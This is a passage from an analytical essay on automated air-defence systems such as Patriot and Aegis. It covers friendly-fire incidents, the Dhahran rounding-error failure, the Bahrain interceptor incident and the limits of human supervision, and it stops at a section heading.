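In the table, the 2-kilometre limit misclassifies only one friendly jet in 2,500, yet two out of three "missiles" are jets. The reason is the base rate, the share of each type of object in the traffic. If M missiles and F friendly aircraft pass the battery, the system recognises a share d of the missiles, and it misclassifies a share e of the aircraft, then the share of "missile" classifications that are right is

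(M × d) / (M × d + F × e).

With the 2-kilometre limit, 8.6 / (8.6 + 16.4), or 34%, of the battery's "missile" classifications are correct. If the same battery, with the same settings, faced 500 missiles while only 500 friendly aircraft were flying, it would correctly classify about 475 missiles and mistake an average of 0.2 aircraft for missiles. More than 99.9% of its "missile" classifications would then be correct. A crew could reasonably trust the system only in the second case.

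The Defense Science Board describes the procedures of Patriot's crews as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which the crews had prepared for. In the 30 days of fighting, however, there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, even a system that recognised every missile could mistake no more than one in 36,000 friendly flights for a missile if nine in ten of its "missile" classifications were to be right.

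The number of batteries increased the risk of misidentification, because each battery that sees an aircraft has its own chance of misidentifying it. The Board counts 41,000 flights and 60 batteries, and puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. At a rate of one fatal mistake per million observations, the chance of at least one during the war would be 92%, and the expected number would be two or three, compared with the two aircraft that Patriot shot down.

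By that per-observation measure, Patriot was extremely accurate. But Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American units over the same month, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly jets, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The per-observation figure probably overstates Patriot's accuracy, since most batteries were too far away to see most flights. The 18% may understate the error rate, because the 11 engagements don't appear to include the automatic shot at the spurious track.

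Testers could not have demonstrated such a low rate in advance. By the 3/n rule, they would have needed about three million observations without a mistake, more than the whole war produced.

The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but some causes can produce several mistakes at once. The Army's briefing reported that in earlier tests and exercises, so many systems sent IFF queries that aircraft transponders became overloaded and jammed. Adding batteries under a crowded sky can therefore raise the error rate of all of them. The Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended fixing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, so that a battery could use an object's position as evidence that it is friendly even when its transponder does not reply.

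The Army later restricted automatic fire by type of target. Under the manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide", but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The restriction applies only after the system classifies the object. In 2003, Patriot units mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18, or a false track near it, for a ballistic missile, so this rule would still have allowed automatic fire against both.

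## Faults in software and interceptors

On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired a Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The crew of the Patriot battery protecting the air base had set it to intercept such missiles, but it didn't fire. The Scud hit an American barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) calls this the most devastating single Iraqi attack of the war.

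In the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot units encountered aircraft that their rules handled badly. At Dhahran, the target was an ordinary Scud, but the Patriot's computer had been running for an unusually long time, more than 100 hours, and a rounding error had grown until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is the main public account.

### How a rounding error hid a Scud

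Patriot's radar begins with a broad search. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the radar's next look and processes only the echoes from a window around that point. If an object appears in this window, called the range gate, the system confirms the Scud and can fire. If the window is empty, the system treats the first detection as false. This helps prevent false alarms, but it works only if the window is in the right place.

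To place the window, the computer multiplies the object's speed by the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the system started, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, where the digits of 0.1 repeat forever (0.000110011001100...), as those of 1/3 do in decimals. Patriot's computer had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest.

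Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, worked out the size of the error. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about one part in a million too small. The calculation for Dhahran is:

- Error in each tenth of a second: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.0000000954 seconds
- Tenths of a second in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

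A Scud travelling at 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time. The first three columns of the table come from GAO. The last column is based on Israeli measurements, which showed that a 55-metre shift was 20% of the window, so the whole window was about 275 metres long.

| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
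| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

When the shift reaches 50%, the Scud is at the edge of the window and the system can no longer track it. After 100 hours the shift was five times that. GAO's distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second, although its text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed the shift would be 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track the Scud.

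Skeel noticed that this explanation is incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar detections, and if both clock readings are 0.343 seconds too low, subtracting one from the other cancels the error. Over a one-second interval, the window would be misplaced by about 2 millimetres.

Skeel found that the errors stopped cancelling because programmers had only partly installed a more accurate way of converting clock time. They had modified the 20-year-old software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change added the new conversion to some, but not all, of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full 0.343-second error in the result. If one second had passed, the computer would have moved the window as if 1.343 seconds had.

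GAO doesn't mention the half-finished improvement, and Skeel doesn't say who told him about it. Skeel's account is still better on this point, because the rounding error alone would have been harmless.

No recording exists of what the Dhahran battery's computer did that night. The Seattle Times reported that Army investigators considered the software the most likely cause but concluded that nobody would ever know the exact cause for certain. GAO names the software as the cause without that reservation. Its auditors examined the program's instructions and could show that a battery in that state would lose track of a Scud, which is strong evidence even without a recording.

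The operators had no chance to correct the mistake. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper on the failure, they were expecting the Scud because a unit farther forward had tracked it on its way to Dhahran, but their own system did not show it. They could not rely on the neighbouring batteries either. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, but one at the airfield was out of action, according to *February 25th Attack on Dhahran*, an internet forum passage that appears to come from a Pentagon paper. Any battery with the same software and a similar running time would also have searched the wrong area.

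### The warnings before Dhahran

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would operate for only a few hours at one site and then move to avoid detection. Even with the mismatched conversions, running for four hours would have shifted the window by only about 9 metres for a target at that speed. The battery at Dhahran had run 25 times as long and faced a target three times as fast, so its shift was about 75 times as large.

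In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the Army generally kept batteries in permanent positions to guard cities and bases, so crews didn't have to move and had less reason to switch the system off. The assumption that they would run it for only a few hours at a time no longer held. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the software limited the running time or warned crews about it.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, Army officials at the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows steadily with time, so they could have calculated with a single multiplication that the system would lose track of Scuds after about 20 hours. They did not do so before the attack. They believed the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

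They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window. They did not say how long, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. The Dhahran battery must have started its last run by about that day.

The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Saǧlam adds that the tapes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but without the highest delivery priority.

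The crew could have prevented the failure without the new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day, and neighbouring batteries could have taken turns. But the officials in Alabama who knew about the drift didn't know how long the batteries were running, and the crew knew how long theirs had been running without realising how much that mattered.

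Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against attaching portable ones during the war for fear of causing an unexpected shutdown. As a result, nobody was measuring the American batteries' error as it grew. The Army learned of the drift only because Israeli commanders used portable recorders.

The fault was repeatable. Anyone with the program, the running time and the Scud's path could have calculated that the battery would not fire. It surprised people only because they judged the weapon by how it behaved soon after starting. If testers had run 1,000 trials with this software, each within an hour of a restart, the window would have shifted by 7 metres at most and the fault would have spoiled none of them. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3%, but only for a system that has just started. More trials of the same kind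 would never have revealed the fault, but one trial on the fifth day of continuous running would have. The Army ran an endurance test after the attack.

### Interceptors left switched on

Nine years later the Army found a similar problem in the interceptors. Crews in South Korea, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia kept some Patriot missiles "hot", or powered up and warm on the launcher. The manufacturer, Raytheon, guaranteed them for six months when hot, but the Army had left some that way for years. In March 2000, CBS News' *Front-Line Missile Defense Fails* reported that half the Patriots on alert had faulty parts.

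Lieutenant General Paul Kern said at a briefing published by the Pentagon (2000) that one of the failing parts was the radio that exchanges signals with the ground station during flight. The hot missiles had passed a connectivity check on their launchers, and technicians found the deterioration only when they took missiles apart at a depot in Texas. The Army's live firings had also succeeded, but most of the missiles fired had come from storage.

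Those firings therefore provided evidence about stored missiles rather than the hot missiles a crew would fire first. Even if both had left the factory on the same day, only the hot missile had spent years under power. Kern did not know whether the hot missiles would have worked. *Army Replaces Hundreds of Patriot Missiles* (Garamone, 2000) reports him as saying that the faults probably would not have mattered, but in the transcript he says, "I cannot confirm to you that they would or would not." The Army still considered the faults serious enough to replace hundreds of missiles in secret within about ten days.

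The commanders had a good reason to keep missiles hot, because warming one up took two to ten minutes and a short-range ballistic missile can arrive sooner. Kern also rejected a six-month rotation because it would have put all the missiles in the same condition. The commanders' mistake was to rely on the Army's sampling of 50 to 70 missiles a year, which had not shown a problem for years.

Ageing of this kind can also make a salvo less reliable. Suppose the faulty part does make an interceptor fail, and half of the hot missiles have it. If those missiles are spread randomly across the launchers, both missiles in a pair fail for this reason a quarter of the time. If they are concentrated on the launchers that have been switched on longest, and each pair comes from one launcher, both fail for this reason up to half the time.

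### Riyadh and Bahrain

The Dhahran battery failed without launching a missile. A battery can also fail after launch, and the missile then falls to the ground with explosives and unburnt fuel on board.

In March 2018, Houthi forces in Yemen fired seven ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia, which claimed to have destroyed them all. Videos from Riyadh appeared to show one Patriot interceptor turning in mid-air, diving into a neighbourhood and exploding, and another blowing up shortly after launch. Falling fragments killed a man there and injured two others, but it is unclear whether they came from an interceptor. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile researcher, argued at the time that Patriot had malfunctioned and that the Saudis had intercepted none of the missiles.

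Lewis also investigated a more serious case in Bahrain, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Before dawn on 9 March 2026, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood on Sitra island injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm, reports that four of the injured were in critical condition and the youngest was two months old.

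The United States said the same day that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood, and called reports of a failed Patriot a "LIE". Bahrain also blamed a drone and did not mention a Patriot. Twelve days later, after questions from Reuters, it acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved. In the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), a Bahraini spokesperson said the Patriot had intercepted an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives. The spokesperson also said that neither the missile nor the drone had hit the ground directly, and that any suggestion of a malfunction was wrong. Bahrain would not say whose missile it was, and neither government offered evidence of a drone.

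In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) of the Middlebury Institute in California reconstructed the flight from public images. Their main evidence is a video filmed about a kilometre from a Patriot site at Riffa. It shows a steep smoke trail, apparently from an earlier interceptor, and then a second interceptor flying low towards the north-east. The second interceptor passes behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later.

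The researchers used geometry to estimate the interceptor's height when it disappeared. The top of the building was 170 metres from the camera and 6 metres above it, a slope of 6/170. The interceptor was between 5,400 and 6,100 metres away, depending on which launcher had fired it, so at that slope it was about 190 to 215 metres above the camera. The camera was about 40 metres above sea level, so they put the interceptor, which was already descending, at about 240 metres above the sea, give or take 20.

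The interceptor disappeared from view 1,000 to 1,700 metres short of the damaged houses. At its estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 kilometres per second, it would have flown another 1,400 to 1,700 metres before the flash. This puts the flash over the neighbourhood or within several hundred metres of it, although the estimate is too rough to identify a street. The absence of a bang in the video supports this distance, because the sound would have taken nearly 22 seconds to reach the camera from Mahazza and the video ends 19 seconds after the flash.

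The Riffa battery had been in place since at least 2009, about 15 years before Bahrain received its own Patriots, and its layout resembles that of other American sites. From this evidence, Lewis and colleagues concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion. Reuters showed the analysis to three outside specialists, who found no reason to dispute it.

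The researchers are less confident about why the interceptor was there and what made it explode. They think the likeliest explanation is that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second failed. They also considered that the interceptor hit a low-flying drone, as Bahrain says, or that the battery fired at a false radar return. They thought it would take too many coincidences for the Patriot to have missed and fallen into the sea while a drone exploded over the houses.

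The damage suggests that a Patriot warhead exploded in the air. An Iranian Shahed-136 drone carries 50 kilograms of explosives and usually detonates on impact, but satellite images show no crater. The damage covers parts of four streets, and fragments also struck a house about 120 metres farther along the interceptor's path. The older Patriot interceptor, the PAC-2, has an 84-kilogram warhead designed to throw such fragments, while the newer PAC-3 has a very small one.

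This evidence counts against the first US account, that a drone hit a house. It is much weaker against Bahrain's later account, in which a Patriot warhead also exploded above the houses. To choose between that account and a failed interceptor, the researchers rely mostly on the lack of drone debris and the difference between the two flight paths.

The missing debris proves little, because neither the researchers nor Reuters could obtain pictures of fragments from the Patriot either, and everyone now agrees that there was one. Residents were also afraid to talk, and Human Rights Watch had documented arrests of people who posted videos of attacks. The flight paths are better evidence. If the battery fired both interceptors at the same target, the low path of the second suggests that something went wrong. But the researchers could not rule out that the crew had spotted a separate drone near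 the ground and fired the second interceptor low on purpose. The battery's records would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

A failed second interceptor is a plausible explanation, perhaps the best one, but the cause remains disputed. Airwars still graded the incident "contested" in its July 2026 update.

The firing mode is not public either. If the interceptor failed, a person's approval of the shot may have made little difference to the outcome. If it was deliberately aimed at something just above the rooftops, the mode matters a great deal, because either a crew accepted the danger to the people below or the system fired under a preset rule. Lewis and colleagues consider such a shot irresponsible whether the target was real or false. They estimate that a PAC-2 warhead contains about 50 kilograms of explosives, as much as the drone carries, so an interception at that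 height could double the amount exploding over the houses.

### Where a failed interceptor lands

A kill probability doesn't measure what happens to an interceptor that fails. The interceptor may fly past the target and fall into the sea, or turn back towards a city. Two batteries with the same success rate can therefore pose different risks to people on the ground if one fires over open water and the other over apartment blocks.

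A salvo can make the record even more misleading. If the first of two interceptors destroys the target and the second crashes into a neighbourhood, the engagement counts as a success. This may have happened in Bahrain, but nobody outside the armed forces knows whether the first interceptor hit anything.

Firing more interceptors also creates more chances for one to go astray. Suppose 1 interceptor in 1,000 goes badly off course, and a force faces 1,000 missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each missile, with a kill probability of 0.8, it can expect to stop 800 missiles and have one interceptor go astray. If it fires two at each and misses are independent, it can expect to stop 960 and have two go astray. The second shot is well worth the added risk if each missile would have hit a city, but it is much harder to justify against cheap drones heading for an empty field, particularly if the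 interceptors have to cross a town to reach them.

Officials told Reuters that Patriot misfires are rare, though one hit a farm in Qatar in 2007. They gave no rate, but even at a hypothetical 1 in 1,000, a force that fired 2,000 interceptors would have an 86% chance of at least one misfire.

Successful interceptions can also cause damage. In November 2026 Bahrain said it had intercepted several Iranian attacks and that falling shrapnel had caused damage but no casualties, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran says targeted 2 US Patriot radar systems in Bahrain* (2026). Commanders can foresee some of this harm even when they cannot predict which interceptor will fail. They know where the launchers stand and who lives under the likely flight paths, so they can move a launcher or forbid low shots in certain directions. Both precautions may leave gaps in the defence, and commanders cannot tell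 from a success rate whether the reduced risk to people on the ground justifies those gaps.

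## What a supervising operator can and cannot correct

Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to stay within "meaningful human control", partly because a person can override them. Bode and Watts quote this judgement and dispute it.

An operator can sometimes keep the weapon from hitting the wrong target by stopping the launch or, on Patriot, by aborting the interceptor in flight. An override does not help with some other failures. At Dhahran, the system failed to fire at a missile that did not appear on its screens, so the crew had nothing to override. An interceptor that turns back towards a city may explode before anyone can react.

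### Conditions for a useful intervention

To stop a wrong shot, an operator needs four things:

- Time to notice the mistake, decide and act. The Patriot crew whose battery fired at a spurious track in 2003 did not have it.
- Information that does not come from the same source as the machine's mistake, such as a list of friendly flights or another ship's radar.
- The skill to doubt the machine, which includes knowing how it tends to go wrong.
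- Authority to stop the shot, and enough confidence to use it.

Bode and Watts want international law to require something similar. Operators would have to understand how the system selects targets, where it is weak, and the situation around them. They would also have to be able to examine the system's choice of target without over-trusting the system and, as a standard requirement, be able to abort.

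All four conditions have to hold in the same engagement. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

An invented example shows why independent information matters. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 shots, 20 of them at friendly aircraft. An operator who sees only a "missile" symbol can't tell those 20 from the other 980. If the operator stops 5% of shots out of general caution, that saves one friendly aircraft but also stops 49 shots at real threats. Now suppose the operator has a good list of friendly flights and stops 80% of the wrong shots, but still 5% of the right ones. That saves 16 friendly aircraft and still stops 49 shots at real threats. Intervening this way is worthwhile if a wrong shot does more than about three times as much harm as a missed threat.

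Supervision is much more useful when a larger share of the shots are wrong. In the 2003 war, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly jets. The same well-informed operator would on average have stopped 1.6 wrong shots and 0.45 right ones, which is worthwhile even if letting a missile through does three times as much harm as losing a jet. Supervision is therefore most useful when there are many friendly aircraft and few attacks, but in those conditions an operator may sit for days with nothing to do.

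### Boredom, skill and trust in Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who considers it unrealistic to expect people to watch an automated system closely through long, uneventful periods.

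Automation gives Patriot operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. People who have been monitoring a system are slower to notice problems than people who have been controlling it, and they take longer to understand them. Hawley interprets Vane's minute of panic as the crew trying to catch up. Over time, operators also lose skills they no longer practise, as pilots do when they rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators only partly solve this, because the extreme situations in which a skilled person is most needed are the hardest to rehearse.

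Crews had also learned to trust the system too much. Some of that trust was reasonable given their experience. But a long run of correct classifications is little evidence of how the system will classify a jet with a failed transponder, and it makes the crew less likely to check when one appears.

Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley worked on studies supporting the view that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first instructed units not to use that mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army relied on it more while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. He recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003.

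That is Hawley's own recollection. He thinks specialists in human performance, his own field, can forecast the kinds of mistakes that crews will make but are very poor at forecasting when or how often those mistakes will happen.

The automatic mode made intervention even harder because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement already under way. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby, but this did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

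The table compares the changes that Hawley considers necessary with what he found in 2017.

| Change sought | How far it had gone by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Accept that the system makes mistakes | Largely made: the Army added checks on the decision to fire and taught trainees to question classifications |
| Train on difficult cases instead of rote drills | Partly made: courses included incidents like those of 2003, mostly as additions to the old curriculum |
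| Train for longer | Little change |
| Keep crews in the job until they are expert | Not made: routine postings still moved them on too soon |
| Test with skilled operators while the design can still change | Not made: most serious evaluation still came when development was nearly complete |

The additions helped but did not solve the problem. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. He also says he no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be.

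This is one insider's account of one weapon. He gives no error rates for crews with more and less training, and his account doesn't cover any changes the Army has made since 2017. Still, he had studied Patriot for more than 35 years and is not hostile to automation, and his criticisms agree with wider research on people who supervise automated systems.

### Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles. The ship had Aegis, then the most capable air-defence system at sea, and its recordings show an airliner climbing normally.

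Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The table compares the recorded flight with what people in the ship's command centre believed. The last row comes from Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a weaker source, although it matches the rest of the evidence on the flight.

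| | Recorded flight | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 400 to 475 miles per hour | The speed of a fighter |
| Height | Climbing | Descending, possibly to attack |
| Coded radio signal | A civilian code, sent continuously | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

Part of the confusion came from a reassigned track number. Aegis gives each track a number, and the crew knew the airliner as 4474. The frigate Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one object, kept 4131 for the airliner and gave 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, that was correct for the American jet, but Rogers was asking about the airliner.

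Rogers asked for another look at the target before he fired, as a careful supervisor should. But the answer came from the same system, under a label that now referred to a different jet, so it gave him no independent information. That jet was flying at 450 knots, or 518 miles per hour, which may also explain why Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, at first wrongly announced that the airliner had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists that speed among several claims that Fogarty corrected, along with Crowe's statement that the aircraft was outside its normal air corridor.

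Nearby ships had independent information about the aircraft. David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, saw that it was climbing gradually and sending none of the signals expected from an F-14, and he judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that Vincennes had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself. A second frigate, the Montgomery, also tracked the aircraft as flying level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

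*Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), a book on military decisions for the Royal Australian Air Force, uses Vincennes as a case study. Its foreword stresses that even the most junior member of a team must be confident enough to speak up, since that person may know the most about the problem. Carlson's silence is a harder case, because he was a ship's captain with no reason to be timid, and he deferred to a machine on another ship.

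The Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports plans to modify the displays of approaching targets and to give Aegis operators psychological tests. Changing the displays addresses the cause more directly, because a psychologically fit operator can still ask about the wrong track number.

In the Vincennes case, people added errors that the sensors had not made, although the case is sometimes cited as an example of automation out of control. A simple automatic rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner if it had used the recorded data. The same rule would also let a missile in level flight reach the ship, so this is not an argument for adopting it. The case does show that a human decision can be less predictable than a machine's, even when both start from the same measurements.

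### Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken both for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by Houthi forces in Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second, fired within about a minute, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and fell into the sea.

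The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. As on the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire, and no public account suggests that Aegis fired by itself. But he depended on equipment that was failing in ways his crew did not fully know about.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detailed account of the faults. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down that night. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead could have helped, but its radar had problems too.

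Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. People aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown". Investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

A fault is far more dangerous when the crew does not know about it. Suppose, before any IFF query, that an unknown object near the carrier is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. A missile never replies to a query. If IFF works, perhaps 1 friendly jet in 100 also fails to reply, so a silent object is ten times as likely to be a missile as a jet. If IFF is faulty and gets no reply from half of all friendly jets, a silent object is still five times as likely to be a jet. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF works will therefore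 be about 91% sure that a silent object is a missile, when the correct figure is 17%.

The cruiser's crew had also had little chance to learn how the rest of the group operated. Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack on the cruiser of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior may be making a mistake.

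The investigators still put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes them as concluding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the ship. (TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The captain left the ship in early 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not establish whether the Navy fired him for cause.

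The finding against the captain seems fair but incomplete. The investigators judged that he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems beforehand, but they also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the growing risk in the strike group. By the time the captain had to decide, he had low awareness of the situation and his team could not help him recover it.

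Nobody corrected the mistake quickly, either. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, an officer who could halt the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. To prevent the second launch, that officer would have had to understand the first one and act within about a minute. The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. The public accounts don't include a reason, so it is unclear whether anyone recognised the jet.

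Navy officers who briefed reporters anonymously said that the fault in the identification software existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. These claims come from the briefing, not the investigation report. If the officers were right about the fault, crews on many ships were relying on the same faulty evidence. The supervisors on each ship could then all have made the same mistake for the same reason, as in a common-cause failure of interceptors.

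Friendly fire also happens without automated air defence. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly because the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot them down. If that account is right, the losses show that misidentification still happens when a person controls every shot, and they are not evidence that an automated system failed.

### Has human control become meaningless?

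Bode and Watts draw a much broader conclusion from cases like these. They argue that air-defence practice has made human control "meaningless" in two ways. Operators can't deliberate properly because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Human control has also shrunk as each generation of weapons has taken over more tasks. Bode and Watts call the roles left to operators "minimal but impossibly complex".

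They also think this practice has created an unspoken norm, because governments have become used to a small human role in air defence and now treat it as appropriate without ever having debated it openly. The campaigners' acceptance of Iron Dome and Phalanx is good evidence for this part of the argument, since even people who want strict rules had come to see these weapons as unproblematic.

Their evidence for the loss of control comes from a catalogue of 28 systems and a set of case studies. The catalogue follows upgrades over time and uses a system's reaction speed and the number of targets it can track or engage at once as proxies for human control. The case studies cover Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

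Reaction time and tracking capacity both measure the machine rather than its operator. A gun that reacts in five seconds leaves almost no time to think for an operator who learns of the target only when the gun detects it, but a crew warned by a distant radar may have had several minutes. Similarly, a radar that can track 100 objects may be tracking only three. The catalogue shows that machines have taken over more of the engagement, but it can't show what operators do.

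The case studies have a different weakness because they cover only failures. If supervisors stopped 90 of every 100 wrong shots, the public record would consist mostly of the other ten, and a study of that record would make supervision look useless. The cases can show how intervention fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The Vincennes case supports the claim that operators face too much complexity, since a reused track number misled an entire command centre. It gives less support to the claim that machines have taken over the decision, because Rogers himself decided to fire. Bode and Watts argue persuasively that an "abort" button does not amount to control. The stronger claim, that control has in general become meaningless, would require evidence about ordinary operations that only the armed forces have.

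### What supervision can still do

Few cases of operators correctly holding fire are well documented, partly because a correct decision not to shoot may leave only a log entry, whereas wrongly destroying an aircraft leads to an inquiry. Carlson's judgement on the Sides is the clearest case in the record of these incidents. He had a less capable radar than Rogers, a similar view of the same aircraft and the same reasons to fear an attack, and he correctly concluded that it was an airliner.

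After Patriot batteries fired at false targets in the 1991 Gulf War, units switched them to manual mode, which put soldiers back into the decision. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in automatic mode during that war. None ended in a shootdown, but he does not explain why, so we can't assume that operators prevented one every time.

Some organisations supervise complicated and dangerous systems well for years. Hawley names air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, whose staff stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. He does not include Patriot units. These habits are hard to maintain, and several of these organisations had to develop their own culture, which often puts them at odds with the larger institutions they belong to.

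Much of the useful work happens well before anyone has to decide whether to take a particular shot. According to the foreword to Maclean's book, the last minutes are usually too late to prevent catastrophic errors in general, and the critical mistakes often concern things under one's own control. On Gettysburg, those things included whether IFF worked and which aircraft were still in the air. A crew that had checked both earlier in the evening would have needed far less skill at the moment of firing.

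In a heavy attack, close supervision also risks blocking shots that should be fired. An operator who wrongly stops 5% of correct shots would leave two missiles in a raid of forty with no shot fired at them. Hawley therefore supports a high degree of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm people who distrust the system. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

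Supervision is easier when attacks and returning friendly aircraft come at separate times. On the night of the shootdown, Gettysburg had to defend the carrier against drones and cruise missiles that came earlier than its crew expected, and then recognise the carrier's own jets as they returned.

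## Engagements unlike those tested

Testers can rarely reproduce conditions like those the USS Gettysburg faced, with friendly jets returning during an attack. An engagement is novel if it differs from the tested conditions in a way that affects the result. Tests measure how often a weapon succeeds in familiar engagements, but its performance over a whole war also depends on how many engagements are novel and how well it performs in them.

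### How far a test record reaches
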